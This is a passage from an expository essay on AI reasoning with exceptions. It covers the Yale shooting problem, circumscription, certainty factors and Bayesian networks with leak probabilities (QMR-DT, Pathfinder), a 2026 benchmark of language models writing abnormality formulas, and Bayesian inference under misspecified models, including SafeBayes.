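3. If someone shoots while the gun is loaded, the person is dead afterward, which is an abnormality in the fact "alive".
4. Whatever is true before an event is still true after it, unless there is an abnormality in that fact at that event.

Someone loads the gun, waits a while and then shoots. No premise gives waiting any effect, so one expects the person to die.

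Every scenario contains at least one abnormality. The gun is loaded before the wait. If it is still loaded at the time of the shot, the death is an abnormality by premise 3. If it is not, it became unloaded during the wait, which is an abnormality by premise 4. Two scenarios contain exactly one abnormality.

| After this event | Expected scenario | Unexpected scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
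| Waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded |
| Shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | "alive" ends at the shot | "loaded" ends during the wait |

Neither scenario's abnormality is part of the other's, so circumscription keeps both. It concludes that the person is alive until the shot and either alive or dead afterward. Hanks and McDermott attribute the second scenario to reasoning backward in time. A program that starts at the end and assumes by default that the person survives the shot can infer that the gun became unloaded during the wait. Circumscription does not favor reasoning forward instead. Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's.

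This story contains nothing unforeseen, since the vocabulary includes the gun, the person and all three events. The methods still could not establish that firing the loaded gun would kill the person.

### Replies to the criticism

Two repairs appeared almost at once. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring scenarios in which abnormalities occur as late as possible, which favors the one where the victim dies from the shot over the one where the gun becomes unloaded beforehand. Vladimir Lifschitz devised a form of circumscription that lets the person writing the premises specify such a preference. Hanks and McDermott discussed both in 1986 and were not satisfied. Circumscription had been appealing because one simple addition to logic was supposed to minimize the right things in any subject. Now somebody had to work out which conclusions were reasonable and then find a special axiom that produced them.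 A preference for late changes is also not always right. If several years pass between the wait and the shot, they note, it is reasonable to assume that the gun is no longer loaded.

Later solutions rest on more general ideas. In *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, Baker and Ginsberg (1989) start from the principle that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it arose. Baker's version of circumscription has a situation for every combination of facts, even combinations that never occur in the story. Every scenario therefore includes a situation in which the person is alive and the gun is loaded, and a shot there would kill. That death counts as an abnormality in both scenarios, but the unexpected scenario also has a gun that unloads itself, so it is no longer minimal.

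Another group of solutions, which Hector Geffner began and Hudson Turner developed, requires every fact to have a cause. A fact may be a direct or indirect effect of an action, or it may persist from an earlier fact that had a cause. The unloading during the wait is ruled out because it has no cause.

Turner's version also deals with ramifications, which the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates with a car. If the ignition is on and the battery is not dead, the engine runs. We can also use this rule backward to diagnose a dead battery when the ignition is on but the engine is not running. But a program that uses the rule backward to predict what happens when the driver turns the key may conclude that the engine stays off, by inertia, and that the battery has therefore just died. Turner avoids this by writing causal rules that work only from cause to effect.

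According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical frame problem is now "more-or-less solved", so nonmonotonic logic can handle the Yale shooting problem. But Hanks and McDermott were right that simply preferring fewer abnormalities was not enough, since the successful solutions all add some account of time, possible situations or causes.

### What defaults gained and what they still need

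A logic that allows for unlisted exceptions lets a program draw a conclusion from incomplete information and withdraw it later, which also makes rules easier to extend. In his 1982 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Marvin Minsky argued that logic was unsuited to common sense, because birds can fly except for ostriches, dead birds and whatever other exceptions anyone might think of. McCarthy responded in a draft, *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), with the rule that a bird can fly unless something prevents it. Each new exception can then be added as a statement without changing the original rule. But exceptions can have exceptions too, and plain default logic has no way to let one default override another. Logics that rank their defaults can do this, but they are considerably more complicated.

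A default rule applies unless there is evidence against it. Until the driver turns the key, circumscription implies that nothing is wrong with the car, even if there is a potato in the tailpipe. This is harmless if the only consequence is that the car fails to start, but the same kind of error is more serious for the cholera patient from the previous section. Suppose MYCIN had included a rule that an antibiotic effective against the infecting organism is sufficient treatment unless something is abnormal. With no abnormality on record, the program would still have recommended two weeks of tetracycline, and the patient's death might have been the first evidence that something was abnormal.

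The program must also be able to express that evidence. MYCIN had no term for death, so a user could not have reported that the treatment had failed. McCarthy acknowledges that circumscription has a similar requirement, since the language must be able to refer to "something wrong with the boat". He also notes that the results depend on the choice of predicates (terms for properties and relations). Describing blocks by which is directly on which can lead to different conclusions from describing them by which is above which.

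The law of inertia also depends on the choice of vocabulary. The philosopher Jerry Fodor invented the word "fridgeon" for any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. In a vocabulary that includes "fridgeon", flipping the refrigerator's switch changes a fact about every particle in the universe, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. Default reasoning therefore works only if somebody has already picked a suitable vocabulary.

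McCarthy did not think probabilities would do better. People usually settle on the normal reading of the river puzzle before they think of bridges or sea monsters, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. The field still moved toward probability. By the end of the 1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probabilistic methods had become practical and were clearly preferable in many applications.

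### Can language models write the exceptions?

If the difficulty is finding the right exceptions, a learning system might supply them. *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) tested eleven large language models on this task. The name is short for abduction, reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them.

Each of the 600 problems contains several small artificial worlds of 9 to 12 objects, which can have properties P and Q and stand in relations R and S. A default rule covers all the worlds. For example, the rule might be that any object with relation R to something with property P has property Q, unless the object is abnormal. Some objects break the rule, and the language model has to write one formula that defines "abnormal" so that the default holds in every world. In a simple case, the objects that break the rule all have relation S to something, so the formula can be "x has relation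 S to some object". Calling everything abnormal would always work, so Batzoglou also counted how many objects each formula marked as exceptions and compared this with a minimum calculated by a logic solver.

The task had three versions. In the first, the worlds were complete and anything not listed was false, which is the closed-world assumption. In the other two, some facts about R and S were unknown. The second version accepted a formula if it worked for at least one way of filling the gaps, and the third only if it worked for all of them. Batzoglou then applied each formula to five new worlds from the same generator, and a formula passed only if it worked in all five.

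| Language model | Passed on the worlds shown | Passed on new worlds | New worlds, complete facts | New worlds, any way of filling gaps | Average formula size (symbols) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95% | 82% | 88% | 69% | 11 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96% | 81% | 85% | 70% | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98% | 70% | 87% | 52% | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 62% | 87% | 49% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 25% | 18% | 33% | 66 |

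The failure rate on new worlds ranged from 18% to 75% among these five. Two weaker systems, GPT-4o and Hermes 4, failed on most of the problems even in the worlds they had seen. All the results date from January to March 2026, so they do not cover later systems.

Batzoglou calls it "validity brittleness" when a formula passes on the worlds shown but breaks the default rule on new ones. He considers this the main failure in the third version of the task. In the other two, he emphasizes "parsimony inflation", in which a formula still works on new worlds but marks about one more unnecessary exception per world than before. But brittleness also appeared outside the third version. When one way of filling the gaps was enough, Claude Opus 4.6 still fell from 98% on the worlds shown to 51% on new ones.

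Long formulas were especially likely to fail on new worlds. The generator built most problems around a formula. Among answers that passed on the worlds shown, 85% of those that were no longer than the generator's formula also passed on the new worlds, compared with 28% of longer answers. GPT-5.4 came closest to the minimum number of exceptions on the worlds shown, but it used very long formulas that split the objects into special cases.

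The new worlds were in some ways easy. They came from the same generator as the worlds shown, but Batzoglou had selected the worlds shown to defeat simple formulas and did not select the new ones that way. The new worlds also used the same two properties and two relations, so the vocabulary could express every exception. An obstacle like the potato would have required a new predicate, which the task did not let the language models introduce.

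## What did probability add, and what did it leave out?

A default such as "the car starts unless something is abnormal" doesn't specify how often something is abnormal. That frequency matters to a driver deciding whether to rely on the car or take the bus. Builders of expert systems had used numbers to express the strength of rules since the mid-1970s, beginning with MYCIN's certainty factors. The flaws in those numbers became one of the main arguments for using probability instead.

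### Certainty factors

Shortliffe and Buchanan devised certainty factors because they distrusted the probabilistic programs of the time. Those programs usually assumed that a patient had exactly one of the listed diseases and that, given the disease, each symptom was independent of the others. Heckerman explains in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that these assumptions made the programs practical to build but were often wrong.

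A certainty factor is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how much a piece of evidence changes belief in a conclusion. In Heckerman's example, Dr. Watson phones his neighbor Mr. Holmes to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is sounding. Watson is a practical joker, so his call supports "the alarm is sounding" with a factor of only 0.5. A second call, from the more reliable Mrs. Gibbons, supports it with 0.9. Two positive factors x and y for the same conclusion combine as x + y − xy, so the two calls together give 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. The alarm in turn supports "burglary" with 0.99. Factors multiply along a chain of rules, so the calls support burglary with 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94.

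Holmes then remembers that earthquakes can set off the alarm, and the radio reports one. The earthquake would explain the alarm, so a burglary is now less likely. Certainty factors give the opposite result. The news supports an earthquake (0.9998), an earthquake supports the alarm (0.95), and more support for the alarm means more support for burglary, whose factor rises from 0.94 to 0.99. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against burglary would wrongly make a burglary less likely after news of an earthquake even when nobody had phoned.

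Heckerman traces the problem to a property of logical rules. If "A implies B" is true and A is true, then B is true, no matter how we learned A or what else we know. Certainty factors treat uncertain rules the same way, although the source of the evidence often matters. After the Chernobyl disaster, for example, radio, television and newspaper reports of thousands of deaths would have counted as three pieces of evidence even if they all came from one source.

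Heckerman's earlier paper, *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), showed that the method was a form of probability theory with hidden independence assumptions that rarely hold in practice. Under this interpretation, a positive factor x multiplies the odds of a conclusion by 1 / (1 − x). Shortliffe himself later joined Heckerman in recommending a probabilistic replacement in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*.

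### The case for probability

*In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) argued that AI researchers did not need certainty factors, default logic or any other special scheme for uncertainty, since "probability is all that is needed". Cheeseman blamed much of the resistance to probability on the idea that a probability is an observed frequency. If it were, a doctor could not give the probability of an infection without records of many earlier patients with exactly the same symptoms. He instead defined probability as a measure of belief in a proposition, given particular evidence.

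When evidence runs out, Cheeseman recommended maximum entropy, which means spreading probability as evenly as the known facts allow. Suppose a die is loaded, but nobody knows toward which number. Each face then gets a probability of 1/6, just as for a fair die, but we expect to revise these figures after some throws. Cheeseman saw this as a way to discover gaps in one's information, because any systematic departure from an even spread is easy to notice. The method still needs a list of possibilities, which is easy to write for a die and much harder for a patient or a car.

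Supporters of probability also appealed to theorems, such as Cox's, which prove that a method of reasoning under uncertainty must obey the axioms of probability if it meets certain conditions of rationality. In *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, Davis objects that these theorems show only that some probabilistic model exists, not that a useful one does.

In *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, Pearl (1988) compared reasoning with rules such as "birds fly" to crossing a minefield with a map the size of a postcard. The map has no room for every mine, but it can mark some areas as more dangerous than others. A probability likewise summarizes exceptions without listing them. This partially answers McCarthy, who had objected that people have no list of bridges and sea monsters to assign probabilities to. On Pearl's view, they don't need the list if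 they have a rough idea of how often something on it occurs.

The same argument explains why certainty factors failed. The number on a rule stands for exceptions that the rule does not mention, and the wording of two rules does not show how their exceptions interact. Pearl concluded that one should assign probabilities to states of the world and calculate the strength of each conclusion from those.

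### Bayesian networks

With six yes-or-no variables, as in Holmes's case, a full table has 64 rows and needs 63 separate probabilities. A Bayesian network, which many of the early papers call a belief network, reduces this number. It is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly. In Heckerman's network for Holmes, arrows run from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, from the alarm to each neighbor's call, and from earthquake to the newscast. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of the nodes with arrows into it. The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of one entry from each table:

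P(e, b, a, n, w, g) = P(e) × P(b) × P(a | e, b) × P(n | e) × P(w | a) × P(g | a).

The letters stand for earthquake, burglary, alarm, newscast, Watson's call and Gibbons's call. This takes 12 probabilities instead of 63 because some arrows are missing. For instance, no arrow runs from burglary to Watson's call, because once Holmes knows whether the alarm sounded, the burglary has no further bearing on whether Watson phones.

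Heckerman gives a burglary a probability of 0.0001 and an earthquake 0.0003. A burglary alone sets off the alarm 95% of the time, an earthquake alone 20% of the time, and the alarm sounds 1% of the time with neither. Summing over the possibilities with his figures gives these results:

| What Holmes has learned | Certainty factor for burglary | Probability of burglary in the network |
|---|---|---|
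| Nothing yet | 0 | 0.01% |
| Both neighbors have called | 0.94 | 0.16% |
| The radio has reported an earthquake | 0.99 | 0.06% |

The two methods give similar results for the phone calls. A factor of 0.94 multiplies the odds by about 17, and the network multiplies them by 16, although 0.94 looks far more worrying than 0.16%. Their results differ after the newscast, when the network correctly lowers the probability of a burglary.

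The network also shows what Pearl meant by a summary. In the 5% of burglaries where the alarm stays silent, the burglar may have cut a wire or the battery may be flat. Holmes doesn't need to think of these causes as long as 5% is about right for all of them together.

### Noisy-OR and the leak probability

A table for a symptom with ten possible causes needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. The noisy-OR rule needs only ten. It assumes that each cause, when present, has its own chance of producing the symptom, independently of the others. The symptom is then absent only if every present cause fails to produce it. If one disease produces a symptom 80% of the time and another 50% of the time, a patient with both diseases has the symptom with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

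A Stanford group used this rule to convert Quick Medical Reference (QMR), one of the largest medical expert systems, into a Bayesian network called QMR-DT. According to *A Tractable Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, the aim was to answer the criticism that probability was impractical in realistic situations. *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, 1991) describes a network with 534 diseases, 4,040 findings (symptoms, test results and items of medical history) and 40,740 arrows between them. The group used the records of about 192,000 hospital patients to estimate how common each disease was. For the arrows, they translated QMR's five-point scale of how often a disease causes a finding into probabilities from 2.5% to 98.5%.

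The plain noisy-OR rule failed when a patient had a finding that none of the diseases under consideration could cause. It gave that finding a probability of zero, and because the program multiplied the probabilities of all the findings, a single zero ruled out the whole explanation. This would have happened often, since some findings are false positives from laboratory tests and others come from diseases outside the network. QMR's developers thought they would need about 750 diseases to cover the important problems of internal medicine.

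Shwe and colleagues therefore gave each finding a leak probability, the chance that it occurs without any of the listed diseases causing it. If the diseases present produce a finding with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the rule becomes

P(finding) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

The largest leak was 0.153, for a rapid heartbeat. The smallest, about 6 in 100 million, applied to several findings, including a blood culture positive for the bacterium that causes tularemia, a rare infection.

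These figures came from rough judgments. QMR already had a score for how important it was to explain each finding. One physician on the team judged how likely each of 44 findings was to come from an important disease, and the team fitted a straight line relating his answers to the scores. The line explained 41% of the variation. To simplify the calculation, the team assumed that all the important diseases were already in the network. The leaks therefore allowed for false alarms and minor complaints, but not for the 200 or so important diseases still missing.

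Another difficulty is that each finding has its own leak and the model treats the leaks as independent. Suppose an unlisted disease causes five findings, each with a leak of 0.0018, the average in QMR-DT. The probability that all five arise through leaks is about 2 in 100 trillion. Now take a listed disease as rare as any in the network, with a probability of 0.00002, which causes each of the five findings only 20% of the time. The probability that a patient has this disease and that it causes all five findings is about 6 in a billion. Unless other findings count against it, the model will assign this wrong diagnosis more than 300,000 times the probability of "no listed disease". A leak can account for one stray finding, but not for the pattern of findings that a new disease produces. A single hypothesis of "some unlisted disease" would avoid multiplying the leaks, but somebody would have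 to decide which findings it makes likely.

### Pathfinder and QMR-DT on test cases

Pathfinder helped pathologists identify over 60 diseases from lymph node samples, using more than 100 features visible under a microscope. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared a version that treated all features as independent, given the disease, with a Bayesian network that represented the dependencies among them. Building the network took about 40 extra hours.

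Heckerman and Nathwani tested both versions on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, the specialist who had supplied the system's knowledge. A pathologist who was not a lymph-node specialist entered the features. The simpler version reached the reference diagnosis in 47 cases and the network in 50. They also weighted each error by its harm to the patient and estimated that the better diagnoses were worth about $6,000 per case. The probabilities were practical to collect, and modeling the dependencies was worth the effort.

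Nathwani judged from the list of features how likely each disease was, and the reference diagnosis was the best one given those judgments. It was not always the patient's true disease. Heckerman and Nathwani had good reason to use this reference, because a nonspecialist's mistakes in reading the slides would otherwise have hidden the differences between the two versions. But it means the study measured how well Pathfinder reproduced its own expert's reasoning. Both versions also assumed that every patient had exactly one of the listed diseases, which Heckerman and Nathwani considered reasonable because the list was so long. If a patient had a disease that was not on the list, Pathfinder would have divided 100% of the probability among diseases the patient didn't have, much as the logical model of the car wrongly identified the spark plugs as the fault.

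Middleton, Shwe and colleagues reported the tests of QMR-DT in a second part of the 1991 paper. They started with 62 cases from a service that trains physicians and rejected 21 because the correct diagnosis was missing from QMR or from the older knowledge base behind QMR-DT. This was sensible for comparing two programs, but it removed the third of the cases in which the disease was an unknown unknown. They also set aside cases with several diseases and cases used in development, which left 23 for the test.

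| Position of the correct diagnosis | QMR | QMR-DT | QMR-DT with every leak set to 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Among the first 5 | 21 | 18 | 14 |
| Among the first 20 | 22 | 20 | 16 |

The difference between QMR and QMR-DT was not statistically significant. Setting all the leaks to the same tiny value, however, made the results significantly worse. In a case of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries, the correct diagnosis fell from 1st place to 352nd, probably because a model with almost no leak has to attribute every trivial finding to a disease. Giving all the diseases the same prior probability made no significant difference. So in these cases, allowing for unlisted causes mattered more than using hospital statistics on how common each disease was.

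Both projects also mistakenly assigned a probability of zero to things that could happen. Nathwani had said that certain clusters of cells never appeared in most of the diseases, then saw a few of them in unexpected places while evaluating an early version of Pathfinder. Koller's lecture slides on the system list the removal of incorrect zeros among its later improvements. In QMR-DT, the hospital statistics showed 3,000 patients with primary aldosteronism, a hormone disorder, and all 3,000 appeared to be women. The program therefore gave men a zero probability of having the disorder, and when a test case involved a man who had it, no amount of evidence could raise that probability. Because they knew the right answer to the test case, Middleton and colleagues were able to find the error and enter a small positive number by hand.

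### The car with and without a leak

A car that may not start shows what a leak can and cannot do. The driver has checked the fuel and battery, and both are fine, so the only cause left in the model is a faulty starter. This fault has a probability of 0.01 and always prevents the car from starting. The leak probability is 0.001, so even when the starter is sound, the car fails to start on one morning in 1,000.

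When the car does not start, the product for a faulty starter is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and the product for a sound one is 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099. The probability of a faulty starter is therefore 0.01 / 0.01099, or about 91%. The result depends heavily on the leak:

| Leak probability | Faulty starter, once the car has failed to start | Something else, once the starter proves sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | undefined |
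| 0.0001 | 99% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 100% |

Suppose the driver now tests the starter and finds that it works. Without a leak, Bayes' rule again requires dividing by zero, which is the counterpart of a contradiction in logic. With a leak of any size, the probability of "something else" becomes 1. But no other variable depends on "something else", so the model can't help the driver decide what to inspect next, estimate the cost of a repair or judge whether to turn the key again.

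### When one number for all the exceptions is enough

Eric Horvitz (2008), who worked on both Pathfinder and QMR-DT, took up this limitation in his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World*. He called for AI to move beyond its "closed-world aspects". In logic, an open-world system does not make the closed-world assumption. Horvitz used the term more broadly, for systems with some means of coping with gaps in their own representations. By that standard, most probabilistic systems were still closed-world. Those used for diagnosis could represent uncertainty about which listed disease a patient had, but not about whether the list was adequate. QMR-DT's leaks were a small step toward an open world, but Pathfinder's list of diseases was entirely closed.

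A defender of probability can reply that people often don't need to know what the exception is. Suppose a new starter costs $200 and a mechanic who can fix anything charges $400. Before anyone has tested the starter, the driver can replace it and call the mechanic only if that fails, at an expected cost of $200 + 0.09 × $400 = $236, compared with $400 for calling the mechanic at once. Replacing the starter first is the better choice whatever makes up the other 9%, because the mechanic charges the same for potatoes and chewed cables.

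This reply is sound as long as the exceptions have similar consequences. For example, when Heckerman and Nathwani worked out the harm of each wrong diagnosis for Pathfinder, they could sort the diseases into 36 groups, each with the same treatment and outlook. Confusing two diseases within a group did the patient no harm, but mistaking Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, for mononucleosis, a benign infection, was often fatal. A leak probability combines exceptions regardless of their consequences. If a tenth of the driver's "something else" cases were cracked fuel lines, and trying the new starter in those cases caused a $50,000 fire, the expected cost of replacing the starter would rise from $236 to about $690. Calling the mechanic would then be the better choice, but the model would not show this.

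The exceptions must also stay about as common as they were. Heckerman reports his colleague Max Henrion's observation that the chance that a disease causes a given symptom is fairly stable, while the chance that someone with the symptom has the disease changes with how common that disease and its rivals are. A leak changes in the same way, because it depends on how common all the unlisted causes are. If the neighborhood children take up the potato trick and the car fails to start on 5% of mornings when its starter is sound, the true probability of a faulty starter when the car won't start falls to 17%, and replacing the starter first costs $533 on average. A model with the old leak would still put that probability at 91% and recommend a new starter.

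## What happens to a Bayesian reasoner when the truth is not among its hypotheses?

Bayes' rule compares the listed hypotheses only with one another. As in the car example, the last step scales the products so that they add up to 1, which removes any information about their original size. If the evidence were a million times less probable under every hypothesis, the total would shrink by the same factor and the final probabilities would stay the same. So a hypothesis can come out nearly certain because it fits the evidence well, or only because the others fit even worse.

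Statisticians call a probabilistic model misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true. The car model with an outdated leak was misspecified, and so was Pathfinder for any patient whose disease was not on its list.

### A coin that fits neither hypothesis

Suppose a coin lands heads 45% of the time, but the model allows only 20% or 60%, with equal prior probabilities. In 100 tosses the coin lands heads 45 times. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 60% by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.8 = 1/2. The final odds are 3⁴⁵ / 2⁵⁵, or about 82,000 to 1.

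The 60% hypothesis now has a probability of 99.999%, although it fits badly. A coin that really landed heads 60% of the time would produce 45 heads or fewer in about one out of 600 such runs. More data strengthens the mistaken confidence, since 450 heads in 1,000 tosses would raise the odds to about 10⁴⁹ to 1. Someone who relied on the model to bet a dollar on heads at even money would expect to gain 20 cents per toss but would lose 10 cents on average.

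The hypothesis that wins is the one nearest the truth, as measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the true distribution and Q is a hypothesis, the divergence is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. It measures how far, on average, the logarithm of the probability that Q gives to an outcome falls short of the logarithm of its true probability. It is zero only if Q is exactly right. For the coin, it is 0.45 × ln(0.45 / 0.6) + 0.55 × ln(0.55 / 0.4) ≈ 0.046 for the 60% hypothesis and 0.159 for the 20% hypothesis. The difference, 0.113, is the average amount that each toss adds to the logarithm of the odds. A hundred tosses add about 11.3, which gives odds of 82,000 to 1 again.

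KL divergence can rank hypotheses differently from ordinary distance. If a coin lands heads 39% of the time, the 20% hypothesis is off by 19 percentage points and the 60% hypothesis by 21, but the KL divergence is smaller for 60%, so the reasoner's belief would still concentrate there.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior probability concentrates on a particular set of hypotheses as data accumulate. This set depends on the model, the prior and the true source of the data. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes it as the hypotheses nearest the truth in KL divergence, among those the prior allows.

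More than one hypothesis may be nearest the truth, and Berk showed that belief then need not settle on any one of them. Suppose the coin is fair and the model allows only 25% or 75% heads, which are equally near the truth. Each head multiplies the odds for 75% by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After 100 tosses, a typical gap between heads and tails is 10, which gives odds of 59,000 to 1 in favor of one of the hypotheses. As the tosses continue, the reasoner is nearly certain most of the time, but the hypothesis it favors changes repeatedly.

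When a reasoner acts on its beliefs, its actions can affect what it observes and therefore which hypothesis is nearest to the truth. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) points out that Berk's result describes where beliefs go if behavior stabilizes, but does not show that behavior will stabilize.

### Hypotheses with a probability of zero

A hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying it. The effect is the same as if nobody had listed the hypothesis. QMR-DT's mistake about men with primary aldosteronism came from a prior of zero.

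A true hypothesis with a tiny prior can overtake its rivals as evidence accumulates, but one with a prior of zero never can. Suppose we add the true hypothesis, 45% heads, to the coin model with a prior of one in a million. Each toss adds an average of 0.046 to the natural logarithm of its odds against the 60% hypothesis. It overtakes that hypothesis after about 300 tosses, and after 1,000 tosses the odds in its favor are trillions to one.

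It is therefore sensible to give every hypothesis some probability, however small. This protects against dismissing a hypothesis too firmly, but not against failing to think of it at all. Some researchers have tried to address the second problem by widening the class of hypotheses, which the next section discusses.

### The odds that the model has failed

A reasoner could notice the problem by calculating the probability of the evidence under the whole model. Suppose a diagnostic model contains two diseases. Disease A has a prior of 0.9 and gives the patient's combination of symptoms a probability of 1 in 100 million. Disease B has a prior of 0.1 and gives it a probability of 1 in a million. The products are 0.000000009 and 0.0000001, so the model gives B a probability of 92%. But the sum of the products is the probability of the symptoms under the model, and it is only about 1 in 9 million.

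A low total does not by itself show that the model is wrong, since any long and detailed list of symptoms is improbable. The total must be compared with the probability of the same symptoms if the model's assumptions are false, as in Laskey's formula from the first section. The formula multiplies the prior odds of failure by the probability of the symptoms if the assumptions are false, divided by their probability under the model. It comes from applying Bayes' rule to "the assumptions are false" and to "the assumptions are true", then dividing the first result by the second. Both results have the overall probability of the evidence as a divisor, so it cancels.

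Suppose the prior chance that the model fails is 0.001, and that it fails only when the patient has an unlisted disease that gives the symptoms a probability of 0.001. The odds of failure are then about 0.001 × 0.001 / 0.000000109, or roughly 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. The corrected probability of any diagnosis is the average of the two models' answers, weighted by these odds. If the unlisted disease rules out the listed ones, B's probability falls from 92% to 9%.

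The table shows how the result changes with the assumed figures.

| Symptoms given A | Symptoms given B | Symptoms given an unlisted disease | Probability of B in the model | Chance that the model has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 92% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 92% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 92% | 0.01% |

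The model gives B the same 92% in every row, so a physician who sees only that figure can't tell the first patient from the third. The first two rows differ only in a guess about a disease that nobody has described, and changing that guess moves the chance of failure from 90% to 8%. Because of this difficulty, Laskey proposed rough warning signals to use in place of the formula.

### M-closed and M-open problems

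Statisticians have names for these situations, which José Bernardo and Adrian Smith introduced in 1994. M stands for the list of candidate models. (A "model" here is one entry on the list, and plays the part of a hypothesis.) *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) gives the definitions as follows:

- In an M-closed problem, the true model is on the list, although nobody knows which one it is.
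- In an M-complete problem, the true model exists but is not on the list.
- In an M-open problem, the researchers know that the true model is not on the list but cannot write it down, perhaps because they lack the time or expertise.

The boundary between M-complete and M-open problems is disputed. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) calls a problem M-complete if someone can conceive of the true process but cannot include it among the hypotheses, and M-open if nobody can conceive of it. A potato in the tailpipe is M-open by this definition, at least for a driver who has never heard of the trick. It fits the earlier definition of M-open less well, because such a driver doesn't know that the list of hypotheses is incomplete.

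Bayesian model averaging, the usual way to combine several models, weights each model's prediction by the model's probability. This is appropriate for M-closed problems. In the other two cases, the average eventually puts all its weight on the single model nearest the truth in KL divergence, as with the coin. According to *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024), the standard software nevertheless assumes by default that the true model is on the list. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) describes both the M-closed and M-complete views as simplifications of reality.

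### When belief misses even the nearest hypothesis

In Berk's result, belief settles on the nearest hypothesis, which is often good enough, but it may take a very long time to get there. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) demonstrated this with linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics.

A linear regression model predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise. Their main experiment had 50 possible inputs, of which only the first four mattered, each with a weight of 0.1. The Bayesian reasoner had to work out how many inputs to include and how to weight them. Its hypotheses included the correct weights, but all assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere. In reality, about half the data points were "easy", meaning that the inputs and the outcome were all exactly zero, with no noise.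 The other points had twice the noise variance used in a comparison experiment where the model was correct, so that the overall variance was the same in both experiments.

When the model was correct, standard Bayesian inference performed excellently. With the easy points, it gave most of its probability to models with far too many inputs and made bad predictions with too much confidence. It recovered only with a very large sample. Raising the number of possible inputs from 50 to 100 delayed the recovery much further but did no harm in the comparison experiment. Surprisingly, the easy points caused the trouble even though they lay exactly on the line that the reasoner was supposed to find.

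Grünwald and van Ommen trace the failure to the logarithmic score, which Bayesian inference uses to rate hypotheses by how much probability they gave to what happened. No single hypothesis could represent noise that vanished at some points, but an average over many complicated hypotheses could come close. These hypotheses nearly agreed where the inputs were zero and there was no noise, but disagreed elsewhere, so the spread of their average was narrow at the noiseless points and wide at the others. The average got a better logarithmic score than any single hypothesis, including the one nearest the truth, even though the hypotheses in it were individually poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. After about 90 data points, the average had a lead that would have had a probability of less than e⁻³⁰, or about one in 10 trillion, if the model and prior had been right.

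The experiment does not refute Berk's result, which holds only under certain conditions. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) gives examples showing that belief in a misspecified model cannot be relied on to gather at the nearest point without additional assumptions. Grünwald and van Ommen did not prove that belief would stay away from that point forever with infinitely many inputs, although the trend suggested it. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved this for a more artificial problem.

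### Learning more slowly

As a remedy, Grünwald and van Ommen propose giving the data less weight. The reasoner raises P(data | H) to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian inference, and with η = 0 the reasoner learns nothing.

Their algorithm, SafeBayes, chooses the learning rate η from the data. It tries a series of values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and calculates how well, on average, it would predict the next point using one hypothesis picked at random according to the current probabilities. It selects the η with the best total score. Because SafeBayes never scores the average of the hypotheses, hypercompression cannot improve an η's score. Ordinary Bayesian methods for choosing η did not work because they favor the values at which hypercompression occurs.

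SafeBayes did nearly as well as standard inference when the model was correct and far better when the model was wrong. With the easy points, SafeBayes needed about twice as much data to reach a given accuracy as in the comparison experiment, which is reasonable because half the points contained almost no information.

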